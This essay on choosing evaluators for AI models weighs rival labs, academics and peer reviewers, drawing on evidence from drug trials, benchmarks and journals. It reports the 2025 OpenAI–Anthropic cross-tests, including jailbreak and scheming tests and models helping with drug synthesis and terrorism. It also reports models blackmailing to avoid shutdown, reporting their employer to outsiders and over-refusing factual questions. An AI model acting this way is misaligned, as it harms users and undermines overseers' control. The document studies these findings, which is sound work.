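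Personal ties matter less when readers can check the evidence themselves, and in the November assessment they mostly couldn't. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to trust METR's judgment on a question where critics were already challenging its independence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let people who don't depend on the company for access read the full report.

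## Rivals as evaluators

A rival developer doesn't need the tested company's money, and once a model is on sale it can do a lot of testing with an ordinary customer account. Its staff build similar systems and know where they tend to break. It also wins customers when a competitor's product looks unsafe, so it has a reason to keep testing after a contractor would stop. The same motive also makes its reports harder to trust. Rival AI developers have seldom tested each other's models, so most of the evidence about rival evaluators comes from courtrooms, drug trials and the software industry.

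### What opposed advocates can reveal

Many courts let two lawyers argue opposite sides and expect the truth to come out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this should work. In Milgrom's earlier persuasion game, the truth came out only if the buyer was shrewd enough to assume the worst about anything withheld. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can protect a naive buyer too.

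Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests and complies with the other ten. Its developer publishes the 90 refusals, and a rival publishes the ten failures. A reader who believes both reports and never considers what either side left out still gets the correct total. The general argument is that whatever mistaken belief a reader holds, one of the two sides has both the incentive and the evidence to correct it.

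Using rivals as evaluators works only if both sides have the evidence, neither can fake it, and their interests conflict on the point at issue. AI companies may well fail to meet the last condition. If every leading model has the same weakness, a company that publicizes it damages its own product along with everyone else's. Rivals should therefore be better at exposing flaws specific to one company's model than flaws that all the models share.

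Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties already had their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would make the effort to collect it when nobody can observe that effort and pay can depend only on the final decision. Suppose a regulator wants someone to look for evidence that a model is dangerous and for evidence that it is safe. Each search costs $10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. The regulator bans the model if only the search for danger succeeds, and approves it if only the search for safety succeeds. If both succeed, or neither does, the regulator leaves things as they are.

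A single investigator who gets a reward whenever the regulator acts has a 30% chance of earning it after one search and a 42% chance after two. The second search adds little because it may turn up evidence that cancels the first. The reward must be about $83,000 to make the second search worthwhile, which gives the regulator an expected cost of $35,000. Two advocates, each paid only if their own side wins, each have a 21% chance of success. Each needs a reward of about $48,000, and the regulator's total expected cost is $20,000. If searches succeeded more than half the time, no reward of this kind would persuade one investigator to do both.

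A company that tests a rival's model has an incentive to find faults, like an advocate hired to argue one side, but nobody has to pay it. The argument for using a one-sided evaluator is weaker where a regulator can check the evaluator's work, as in the Gujarat pollution audits, because the evaluator's pay can then depend on accuracy.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that advocates search harder. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had law students play lawyers who could buy facts about a case. Those who represented one side searched most diligently when the facts were unfavorable to their client. But this extra searching made weak cases look stronger than they were. An AI developer with a plainly unsafe model would likewise have the most reason to search for reassuring results.

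### How a rival's tests can mislead

The obvious danger is that a rival will exaggerate. In the earlier worked example, only 58% of the hostile evaluator's adverse findings were right. Publishing the evidence would help a lot. If outsiders could rerun the rival's prompts and dismiss nine in ten of its false alarms without dismissing any real failures, 93% of the remaining adverse findings would be right. But rerunning a prompt doesn't show how much a failure matters, so a rival could still describe a trivial one as a crisis.

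A company can also unintentionally choose tests that favor its own product. Its engineers have spent years improving the model on the company's own tests, which reflect what the company thinks a good model should do. A model from a competitor with other priorities will often score worse on them.

Rivals may also go easy on each other, which is harder to spot. Suppose publishing an embarrassing finding is worth g to a company, but the other side will retaliate, causing a loss of c in each later exchange. If the chance of another exchange is always δ, the expected loss is δc/(1 − δ), and the company does better by keeping quiet whenever that exceeds g. For a finding worth 3c, the company publishes if the chance of another exchange is 50%, because the expected loss is c, but keeps quiet if the chance is 80%, because the expected loss is 4c. Regular testing would catch more problems than a single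 exercise, but it also gives both sides more reason to hold back findings.

Companies do seem to behave this way over prices. Evans and Kessides (1994) found in *Living by the "Golden Rule"* that American airlines charged more on routes where the carriers also competed with each other on many other routes. An airline that started a price war on one route could expect retaliation on the others. Nobody has shown that AI developers hold back findings for this reason, and a secret understanding would leave little evidence.

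### Company trials of antipsychotics

Drug companies regularly pay for trials that compare their products with a competitor's. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Companies had wholly or partly funded 33 of them. Two physicians read the abstracts of those 33, with the funder and the drugs' names and doses masked, and judged which drug came out ahead. It was the sponsor's drug in 90% of the studies. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

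Two other team members, who knew who the sponsors were, then read the full reports for possible causes. They found some in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording. They judged most of these "subtle rather than compelling", and none requires false data.

A company can give its own drug at the best dose and the competitor's at a dose too low to work well, or raise the competitor's dose so quickly that patients suffer side effects. It can leave out patients who have already done badly on its own drug. It can also measure many outcomes and emphasize the favorable ones. If two drugs are equally effective and a trial compares them on 25 independent measures, there is a 47% chance that at least one will favor the company's drug at the usual 5% significance level. Real measures are correlated, which lowers the figure somewhat.

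Two trials of olanzapine against risperidone, one paid for by each drug's manufacturer, show how an abstract's wording can favor the sponsor. Each abstract emphasized the superiority of the sponsor's drug. Yet in the trial paid for by olanzapine's manufacturer, the drugs didn't differ on 21 of 25 measures of effectiveness. In the other trial, they didn't differ on 33 of 37, including the main outcomes that the researchers had chosen in advance.

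A developer's red team could bias its findings against a competitor's model by running that model with poor settings, picking requests that the developer's own model handles well, counting dozens of kinds of failure, and putting the worst one in the headline.

However, the 90% doesn't measure how biased the data were. Companies presumably prefer to pay for trials they expect to win, and may not publish the ones they lose. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics in the Treatment of Schizophrenia* (Leucht et al., 2009) pooled the results of 78 such trials instead of rating their abstracts. Olanzapine came out ahead of several competitors, and industry sponsorship made little difference to the results. So the trial data may have been much more reliable than the abstracts.

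A large trial funded by the US government also found olanzapine more effective than the other drugs it tested. Critics objected that its doses of three competing drugs were too low. They added that 51% of the patients on olanzapine hadn't had to stop taking a previous antipsychotic, compared with 30% of those on ziprasidone, and that changing drugs is risky for fairly stable patients. Removing company funding evidently doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and a sponsor's favorable result may sometimes be correct.

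Sponsorship affects results across medicine, though less than the antipsychotic abstracts suggest. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that company-funded studies were 27% more likely than others to report favorable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. An outsider who audits a rival's red-team report for procedural errors might therefore find none, even if the report is biased.

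Competition at least made the bias in the antipsychotic trials visible. If only olanzapine's manufacturer had paid for comparisons, doctors would have seen olanzapine win consistently. The conflicting results from rival manufacturers' trials gave doctors a reason to look more closely, but they still had to work out for themselves which trials had been fair.

### Benchmarks, licences and anonymous shoppers

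Some software companies stop customers and rivals from publishing tests of their products. In 1983 David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests of several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle's chief, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without permission, and other vendors copied this term, known in the trade as a DeWitt clause.

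A DeWitt clause makes bad results less likely to be published, because the vendor can approve flattering tests and refuse the rest. But in 2003 a New York judge stopped the security company Network Associates from telling customers that they needed its consent to publish reviews or benchmarks.

Open testing between rivals can also lead to disputes over the results. In 2021 the data company Databricks publicized a university research center's test in which its product ran 2.7 times as fast as its competitor Snowflake's. Snowflake replied that it had run the same test in less than half the time reported for its product. Databricks then objected that Snowflake had used a copy of the test data that Snowflake had prepared itself. Customers could at least run the test themselves, so the dispute was more useful than having no public results. Databricks had also dropped its DeWitt clause, on terms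 that let it test any competitor that tested Databricks.

Consumer organizations don't need a manufacturer's permission because they buy products like any other customer. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, takes no advertising and has anonymous shoppers buy the products it tests. A manufacturer therefore can't send it a specially prepared sample or threaten to withhold the next one.

Special samples have already been a problem in AI evaluation. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one it released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and the public version later ranked much lower.

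A tester with an ordinary account would have avoided that mistake. But anonymous buying works only for products on sale, so it can't reveal problems before release or show what happened during training. Independence also doesn't prevent errors. In 2007 Consumer Reports withdrew a report in which it had failed most of the infant car seats it tested, after federal regulators found that the side-impact tests simulated crashes at about twice the intended speed. The organization had no commercial reason to raise a false alarm. The regulators found the mistake quickly because they could examine how the tests had been done.

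### Project Zero's deadline

Google has run a team called Project Zero since 2014 to find security flaws in widely used software, including software made by its rivals. When the team finds a flaw, it tells the company responsible and gives it 90 days to fix it. If the company misses that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details, unless a fix is nearly ready, in which case it grants a short extension. Since 2021, when a company fixes a flaw in time, Project Zero has waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. Google applies the same rules to its own products.

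The deadline guards against mutual restraint. Once Project Zero has reported a flaw, Microsoft can't offer to overlook one of Google's in return for silence, because the team has already committed to a publication date. In January 2015, Google published a flaw in Windows two days before a fix was due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A Microsoft security executive complained that the decision felt less like principle and more like a "gotcha". Google added a 14-day grace period the following month.

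Companies fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021 (Schoen, 2022, *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics*).

| Company | Flaws reported | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |

The team doesn't ignore its employer's products. But the table can't show whether the team searches them as hard as it searches Apple's, because nobody knows how many flaws each company's software contains. Google's quicker repairs might be due to good engineering, easier communication between colleagues, or differences in the kinds of flaw.

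Even with a fixed deadline, the team can choose what to emphasize. In August 2019 Google's Project Zero described websites that had been breaking into visitors' iPhones. Apple replied that the post gave a false impression of mass attacks, and that the operation had involved fewer than a dozen websites with content related to the Uyghur community. Press reports said the operation had also targeted Android and Windows, which the post didn't mention. Nobody has shown that commercial interest explains the omission, and the researchers may not have known about those attacks. Even so, the post could have left readers with a worse opinion of Apple's products than a fuller account would have.

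AI developers couldn't copy the deadline exactly. A company can usually repair a software flaw within three months, but a prompting technique that bypasses a model's refusals may have no complete fix. Publishing the details could also be dangerous if they included usable instructions for making a weapon. A developer could still commit to announcing by a fixed date that it had found a serious failure, while withholding the sensitive details.

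### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results simultaneously in late August, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters that would have interfered with the tests, but left in place the models' own training to refuse harmful requests.

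OpenAI focused on whether models obey the right instructions, resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), invent facts, and scheme. Anthropic looked at how models behave over long, strange conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, automated agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's staff also built fictional scenarios by hand to tempt models into acts such as blackmail.

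| Tester | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| OpenAI | Following the system's instructions when the user's conflict | Both Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Standard jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead, mostly because of grading errors |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web search | Claude models refused up to 70%; OpenAI's answered more and got more wrong |
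| OpenAI | Scheming in 13 scenarios | Almost no difference between the companies |
| Anthropic | Helping with serious misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Alignment overall | o3 better than Opus 4 on most measures |
| Anthropic | Inappropriate refusals in extreme cases | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, neither simply declared its own the best. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better behaved than its own Opus 4. It also found that Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up endorsing a simulated user's delusions, and that Opus 4 was the most likely to report its employer to outsiders in scenarios involving large-scale crime. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that the OpenAI models made fewer "quasi-spiritual" proclamations than Anthropic's.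 These findings deserve extra weight because they went against Anthropic's commercial interest, but a little less than they otherwise would because Anthropic sells itself partly on candor about safety.

Anthropic's test methods make o3's good result more convincing. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the conversations, and a model might score answers higher when they resemble its own. Most of the tests also used a text format that went against OpenAI's advice for getting the best results, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Both problems, which Anthropic acknowledged, are more likely to have hurt o3 than helped it, yet o3 still came out ahead. They also make the poor results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 slightly less certain, though grader bias is unlikely to explain detailed help with bioweapons or terrorist attacks.

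Several of OpenAI's tests unintentionally favored Anthropic because they had been developed against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's red teamers had found the prompts for the test of conflicting instructions by attacking particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed the same conversations to Claude. Attacks tailored to one model tend to work less well on another, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well and warned against a strict comparison. OpenAI had also developed nearly all of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, yet the two companies' models came out about even. Claude might have done worse than OpenAI's models on scenarios developed against Claude.

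The main argument for using rivals is that a competitor should search hard for weaknesses the developer missed. OpenAI's evaluation of Claude weakens this argument because it mostly used existing tests with minimal changes. Its clean results are therefore weak evidence of what a determined attack would have found. Anthropic's investigating agents could adapt to the model they were testing, which is closer to red teaming.

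OpenAI made at least one choice against its own interest when it left "developer messages" out of its main comparison with Claude to make the comparison fairer. OpenAI's models accept these separate messages and give them priority over what a user says, and Claude had no equivalent. In a test where users tried to talk a math tutor into giving away answers, the developer message raised o3's score above 0.98.

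Other choices may have helped OpenAI. It picked the 60 questions in its jailbreak test to cover subjects that its own policies prohibit, so it judged Claude partly by those policies. One question was which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past. Both Claude models described measures such as segregation and propaganda, and added that understanding them could help prevent a recurrence. OpenAI presented this as a failure, though many history teachers would consider it an acceptable answer.

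The automated grader also made more mistakes about Claude than about OpenAI's models, because it often marked a tactful refusal as compliance. A hostile tester could have published the raw scores, but OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors by hand and concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and the OpenAI reasoning models on that test wasn't real.

OpenAI was less generous in describing the factual tests. It said it preferred a refusal to a wrong answer, and by that standard the Claude models did very well, with extremely low rates of invented facts about people. But in its summary, OpenAI stressed that their refusals limited their usefulness and recommended that Anthropic give the problem "specific attention". When the models did answer short factual questions, Claude and o3 had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Anthropic could have presented the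 same results as a success for Claude's caution. OpenAI also pointed out repeatedly that its new model, GPT-5, had improved on weaknesses Anthropic had found, although GPT-5 wasn't part of the exchange.

The published findings give only limited support to the fear that rivals will go easy on each other. Both companies could expect to deal with each other again, and Anthropic reported that no model showed egregious misalignment. But it also reported that three of OpenAI's models would help simulated users synthesize drugs and plan terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. A company trying to spare its rival would probably not have published that. Anthropic also disclosed that every model it tested, including its own, would attempt blackmail in some scenarios to avoid being shut down. However, this was a single exercise with no promise of a second, and rivals have the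 least to gain from restraint under those conditions.

*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, a repost of TechCrunch reporting, says that shortly after the research ended, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. Anthropic said the team had broken its terms, which restrict using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini wanted to keep access open for OpenAI's safety researchers. Even so, the cutoff gave a rival's testers good reason to know that the other company could withdraw its permission.

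### Proposals for a wider exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly reached another agreement to test each other's models. The Information reported the negotiations in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, and Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage. Around the same time, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. Such work is a looser kind of cooperation than letting a competitor attack one's models and publish the results.

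In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all three, went much further, proposing that leading developers give each other a week or two with every new model before release so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that a competitor had raised. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats and vulnerabilities but don't share unreleased models. xAI isn't a member. Musk was also fighting OpenAI in court at the time, which shows how hard it could be for outsiders to tell whether a rival's warning is about safety or part of another dispute.

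A week or two would be enough to run existing tests, as in 2025, but perhaps not to search properly for new failures. Early access would also show competitors what a company was about to sell. They could time their own releases around it, or delay the launch by a few weeks with a doubtful warning. A false alarm would probably do more commercial damage before release than after, so competitors would be more tempted to exaggerate.

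On September 14 Musk extended the idea to China. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reports that it would cover xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. Each company would let the others test its models for dangers such as helping with biological or nuclear weapons, or deliberately deceiving users. Musk described this as having "competitors grading your homework" instead of grading it yourself.

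American and Chinese developers would have little reason to do each other favors, so they should be less likely to go easy on each other's models than a few companies in San Francisco would be. If a Chinese developer tried hard to break an American model and reported no serious failures, that would be unusually reassuring. An adverse report would be much harder to use, because American readers could easily dismiss it as propaganda, as Chinese readers could an American report on a Chinese model. The tester would need to release enough evidence for someone else to reproduce the failure, but nobody should publish that evidence when the failure involves weapons. The US government already tests Chinese models, and its findings face similar suspicion.

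The proposal is also voluntary, and Curi reports that some people doubt it will happen because the top companies compete so fiercely. Musk made the proposal shortly before President Trump was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, but *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that a sweeping AI agreement at that meeting was unlikely. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments did hold talks on AI that month. Governments would probably have to agree before any company gave an unreleased model to a competitor in the other country, and a developer that fears losing its lead would have its own reasons to refuse.

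## Academics and peer reviewers

University researchers don't sell a competing model, and many can test a public one with an ordinary account. But they compete with each other for publications, grants and jobs. Finding a striking failure in a model helps with all three, while a paper that reports two months of failed attacks may never be published. Researchers also get little credit for repeating someone else's test.

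Publication matters because it is often how a flaw becomes known. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software testers have set rules for whom to tell about a flaw and when. For AI flaws, Carlini wrote a paper and posted it online. When flaws are disclosed this way, findings that aren't interesting enough for a paper may go unreported.

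Suppose twenty research groups each look for a certain failure in the same model, with the neutral evaluator's rates from the earlier table. If the model doesn't have it, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will report it by mistake. A reader who learns that somebody reported the failure, but not that twenty groups looked, will put the chance that it is real at 87%, when the correct figure is 40%. Other researchers can correct such mistakes by rerunning the prompts, but they have little reason to, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

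Direct evidence on how these incentives affect AI researchers is scarce. The nearest comparison may be with critics, who also need to say something new. *Strategic behavior by market intermediaries*, a study of film and video game reviews, compared pairs of reviews that came out together with pairs in which one outlet could read the other's first. The later outlet gave a lower score than the usual difference between the two would predict, especially when they were close competitors. Academics who publish after a well-known paper on a model's flaws have a similar reason to report something worse.

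Academic review can also discourage novelty. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* uses a simple game to show how researchers who need reviewers' approval can end up sticking to prevailing assumptions. A red teamer in that position would look for a new example of a kind of failure that reviewers will recognize, and might neglect a kind that nobody has named yet.

Other incentives favor the developer. Some companies give researchers free credits or deeper access to their models, and many academics could hope for a job at one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to get into the company's programs. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back. Researchers who believe that connections help have a reason to stay on good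 terms with the company, even though their impression doesn't prove favoritism.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

An outside red teamer can break a developer's terms of service simply by testing its model. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the terms of popular systems generally prohibited common research methods such as jailbreaking. A developer could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

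"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case it does describe, the image generator Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that it could reproduce copyrighted images. The artist got no warning or refunds and lost hundreds of dollars.

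A researcher who loses an account can lose much more than the subscription fee, because other projects may depend on the same model. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers therefore choose milder attacks, or test text rather than more provocative images. Others wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Much of the work had focused on OpenAI's models, which were popular and often had lax enforcement, and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own computers without an account. A long list of published flaws in Llama 2 could therefore partly reflect how little researchers risked by testing it.

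All of this would lower the detection rate for the most serious failures, and fear of retaliation could lower the reporting rate too, but nobody knows by how much. The observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protections they propose. The discussions also left out anyone the terms had deterred completely.

Later documents add less independent support than their number suggests. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), who also helped write the original paper, say that companies discourage safety research by "implicitly threatening to ban" people who demonstrate flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes that sentence as documented fact. At the 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of deterred research would be very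 helpful in arguing for legal protection, which suggests that advocates didn't have many.

Longpre and colleagues cite a clearer example from social media, a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. The researchers were describing their own motives, but their accounts at least show that a legal threat can stop research before anyone files a lawsuit.

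### Safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to good-faith researchers. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, it would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets companies sue over unauthorized access to computers, and under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, with an appeals process for mistakes. The company would also promise not to restrict research merely because it might harm the company's interests.

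Under the proposal, people would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, so a criminal posing as a researcher couldn't rely on a claim of good faith. The developer also couldn't be the only judge of good faith, as it could under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. The paper suggests letting universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts. It concedes that a developer could undermine this by choosing only a few partners or leaving out its critics, in which case the choice of evaluator would again depend on the developer.

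After reading an early draft, OpenAI was the first to act, extending its existing safe harbor for security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the boundaries remained somewhat unclear. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by some of the same people, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

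In January 2026 the bug-reporting company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to take no legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. The announcement doesn't mention a promise to keep accounts open, although an exemption from the terms would remove the usual reason for closing one. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer but may not have adopted the standard.

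CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI vetted the members of its red-teaming network and decided who got each job. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish but asked to coordinate the timing, and limited them to what was "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability existed. Applied to a model's behavior, that limit could stop a tester from finding out how often a failure happens, though it is sensible for someone who has broken into a database.

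Reporting systems have improved more than legal protection, but they are still uneven. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and of these only Anthropic's belonged to a developer. Even an anonymous report may not protect a jailbreaker, because the developer can often see which account sent the prompts.

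The same researchers built FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to several developers and public databases at once. A company would find it harder to ignore or conceal a report that others had also received. However, the version released in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

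A developer can also accept a report but dispute its importance. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listened to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, but contested how severe the flaws were, set their own timetables for fixing them, and didn't guarantee to act. Safe harbors wouldn't settle these disputes. They also wouldn't make clean results easier to publish, so they could lead to more adverse findings without making the published record balanced.

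### Reviewers whom authors suggest

Scientific journals provide unusually good data on what happens when the party being evaluated helps choose the evaluator. Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers for their own papers, and editors then decide whether to use them. Two studies compared these reviewers' first recommendations with those of reviewers the editors had found themselves. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006) examined 100 papers that each had one reviewer of each kind. It also reports the results of a similar study by Schroter and colleagues of 329 submissions to ten biomedical journals.

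| | Wager: suggested by authors | Wager: chosen by editors | Schroter: suggested by authors | Schroter: chosen by editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended acceptance | 47% | 35% | 57% | 46% |
| Recommended rejection | 10% | 23% | 13% | 24% |
| Quality of review, out of 5 | 2.24 | 2.34 | 2.58 | 2.64 |

Reviewers suggested by a paper's authors were about half as likely as other reviewers to recommend rejection, but their reviews were about as good. Wager and colleagues scored the reviews without knowing who had suggested each reviewer, which makes the quality result more convincing, although two of the three researchers worked for the journals' publisher. The journals didn't tell reviewers who had suggested them, so gratitude is an unlikely explanation for the leniency. The authors probably just picked sympathetic people. Murrie's experiment showed that forensic experts can lean toward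 a client assigned to them at random. The journal studies suggest that letting someone choose the judge can produce leniency even if the judge doesn't know about the choice.

The largest study, *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022), covers 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. The journal accepted 89% of papers when authors had suggested all the reviewers, 79% when authors had suggested some and editors had chosen the rest, and 67% when editors had chosen them all. The first group was therefore rejected about a third as often as the last.

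Some of that gap may reflect differences between the papers. Among papers that had both kinds of reviewer, the reviewers whom authors suggested were more favorable by 0.22 of a step on a scale of reject, major revision, minor revision and accept. Across all papers, the difference was 0.36. The bias therefore persists when both kinds of reviewer judge the same paper, but it is smaller than one might infer from the acceptance rates alone.

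Authors also seem to know which reviewers to avoid. They could name reviewers they didn't want, and editors occasionally used them anyway. On the 42 papers where Acuna and colleagues could compare unwanted reviewers with ones the editors chose, the unwanted reviewers were harsher by 0.8 of a step. The sample is small, and some of those reviewers may have had grudges, but a developer's power to veto an evaluator may matter more than its power to propose one.

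AI developers have more control over who evaluates their work than authors do, because they usually choose all the outside testers and no editor adds a skeptic. In that respect they resemble the authors in the 89% group. However, journal reviewers judge a finished paper, while a red teamer has to find the failures first. Wager and colleagues noticed that some sympathetic reviewers wrote critical reviews but still wouldn't recommend rejection. If testers behave the same way, a report's list of failures will be more reliable than its overall verdict. But the quality scores measured things like constructive comments and discussion of methods, not the share of a paper's errors that the reviewer caught, so they can't show that a sympathetic red teamer would search as hard as any other.

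In Wager's study, the two groups' recommendations became similar after the authors revised their papers. A developer that fixes the reported failures and has the same people test again might see a similar convergence. That convergence would be reassuring only if the first round had found the serious failures.

Making reviews public doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*, Bornmann and Daniel (2010) studied 552 papers at a journal where authors and reviewers exchange comments in public. According to Acuna and colleagues, the reviewers whom authors suggested were more favorable there too.

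### Reviewers who compete with authors

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested what happens when reviewers stand to gain from giving others low scores. In the experiment, 144 people in Zurich made pictures on a computer, using sliders to distort a face. In each of 30 rounds, participants submitted a picture to one of several exhibitions and scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them. Pictures with high scores went on display. In one version of the game, each displayed picture earned a fixed sum, while in the competitive version, the artists whose pictures were displayed shared the money.

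Balietti reports in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that a consistent number of reviewers deliberately gave lower scores to pictures competing for the same exhibition as their own. Competition also made reviewers agree with each other less. RealKM's *Does peer review in a competitive environment result in important research going* (2016) reports that it increased rejections by 20%.

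The researchers collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from outsiders with no stake in the outcome. By those ratings, tougher reviewing under competition did not improve the average quality of the pictures on display, because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones. One benefit of competition was that people made more varied and original pictures.

Unfair reviewers may be hard to catch. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that the selfish strategy in Balietti's game was to give everyone the lowest score, which is easy to spot. In real life, people can hide their bias by being generous to weak competitors. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) found this pattern among employees who rated each other for promotion. Peers gave lower ratings than other raters did to colleagues who had met the requirements,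 and higher ratings to those who had not. A reviewer who does this could therefore have a normal average score.

Reviewers who know each other may become too generous instead. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, members of six laboratories solved problems and reviewed each other's answers. Under open review, each time a player accepted an answer, the chance that others would accept that player's next answer rose by about 2%. The effect was barely statistically significant, and cooperation made reviewing more accurate, so favors between colleagues aren't always harmful. But AI safety is a small field, and people in it can often expect to meet their reviewers again.

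The art game probably overstates how easily a competitor could bias a red-team report. A reviewer in the game can give a picture a zero without explaining why, but a red teamer, like a rival developer, can exaggerate a failure more easily than invent one. Competition might even help uncover failures, since researchers who need something new to publish have a reason to try attacks nobody else has tried.

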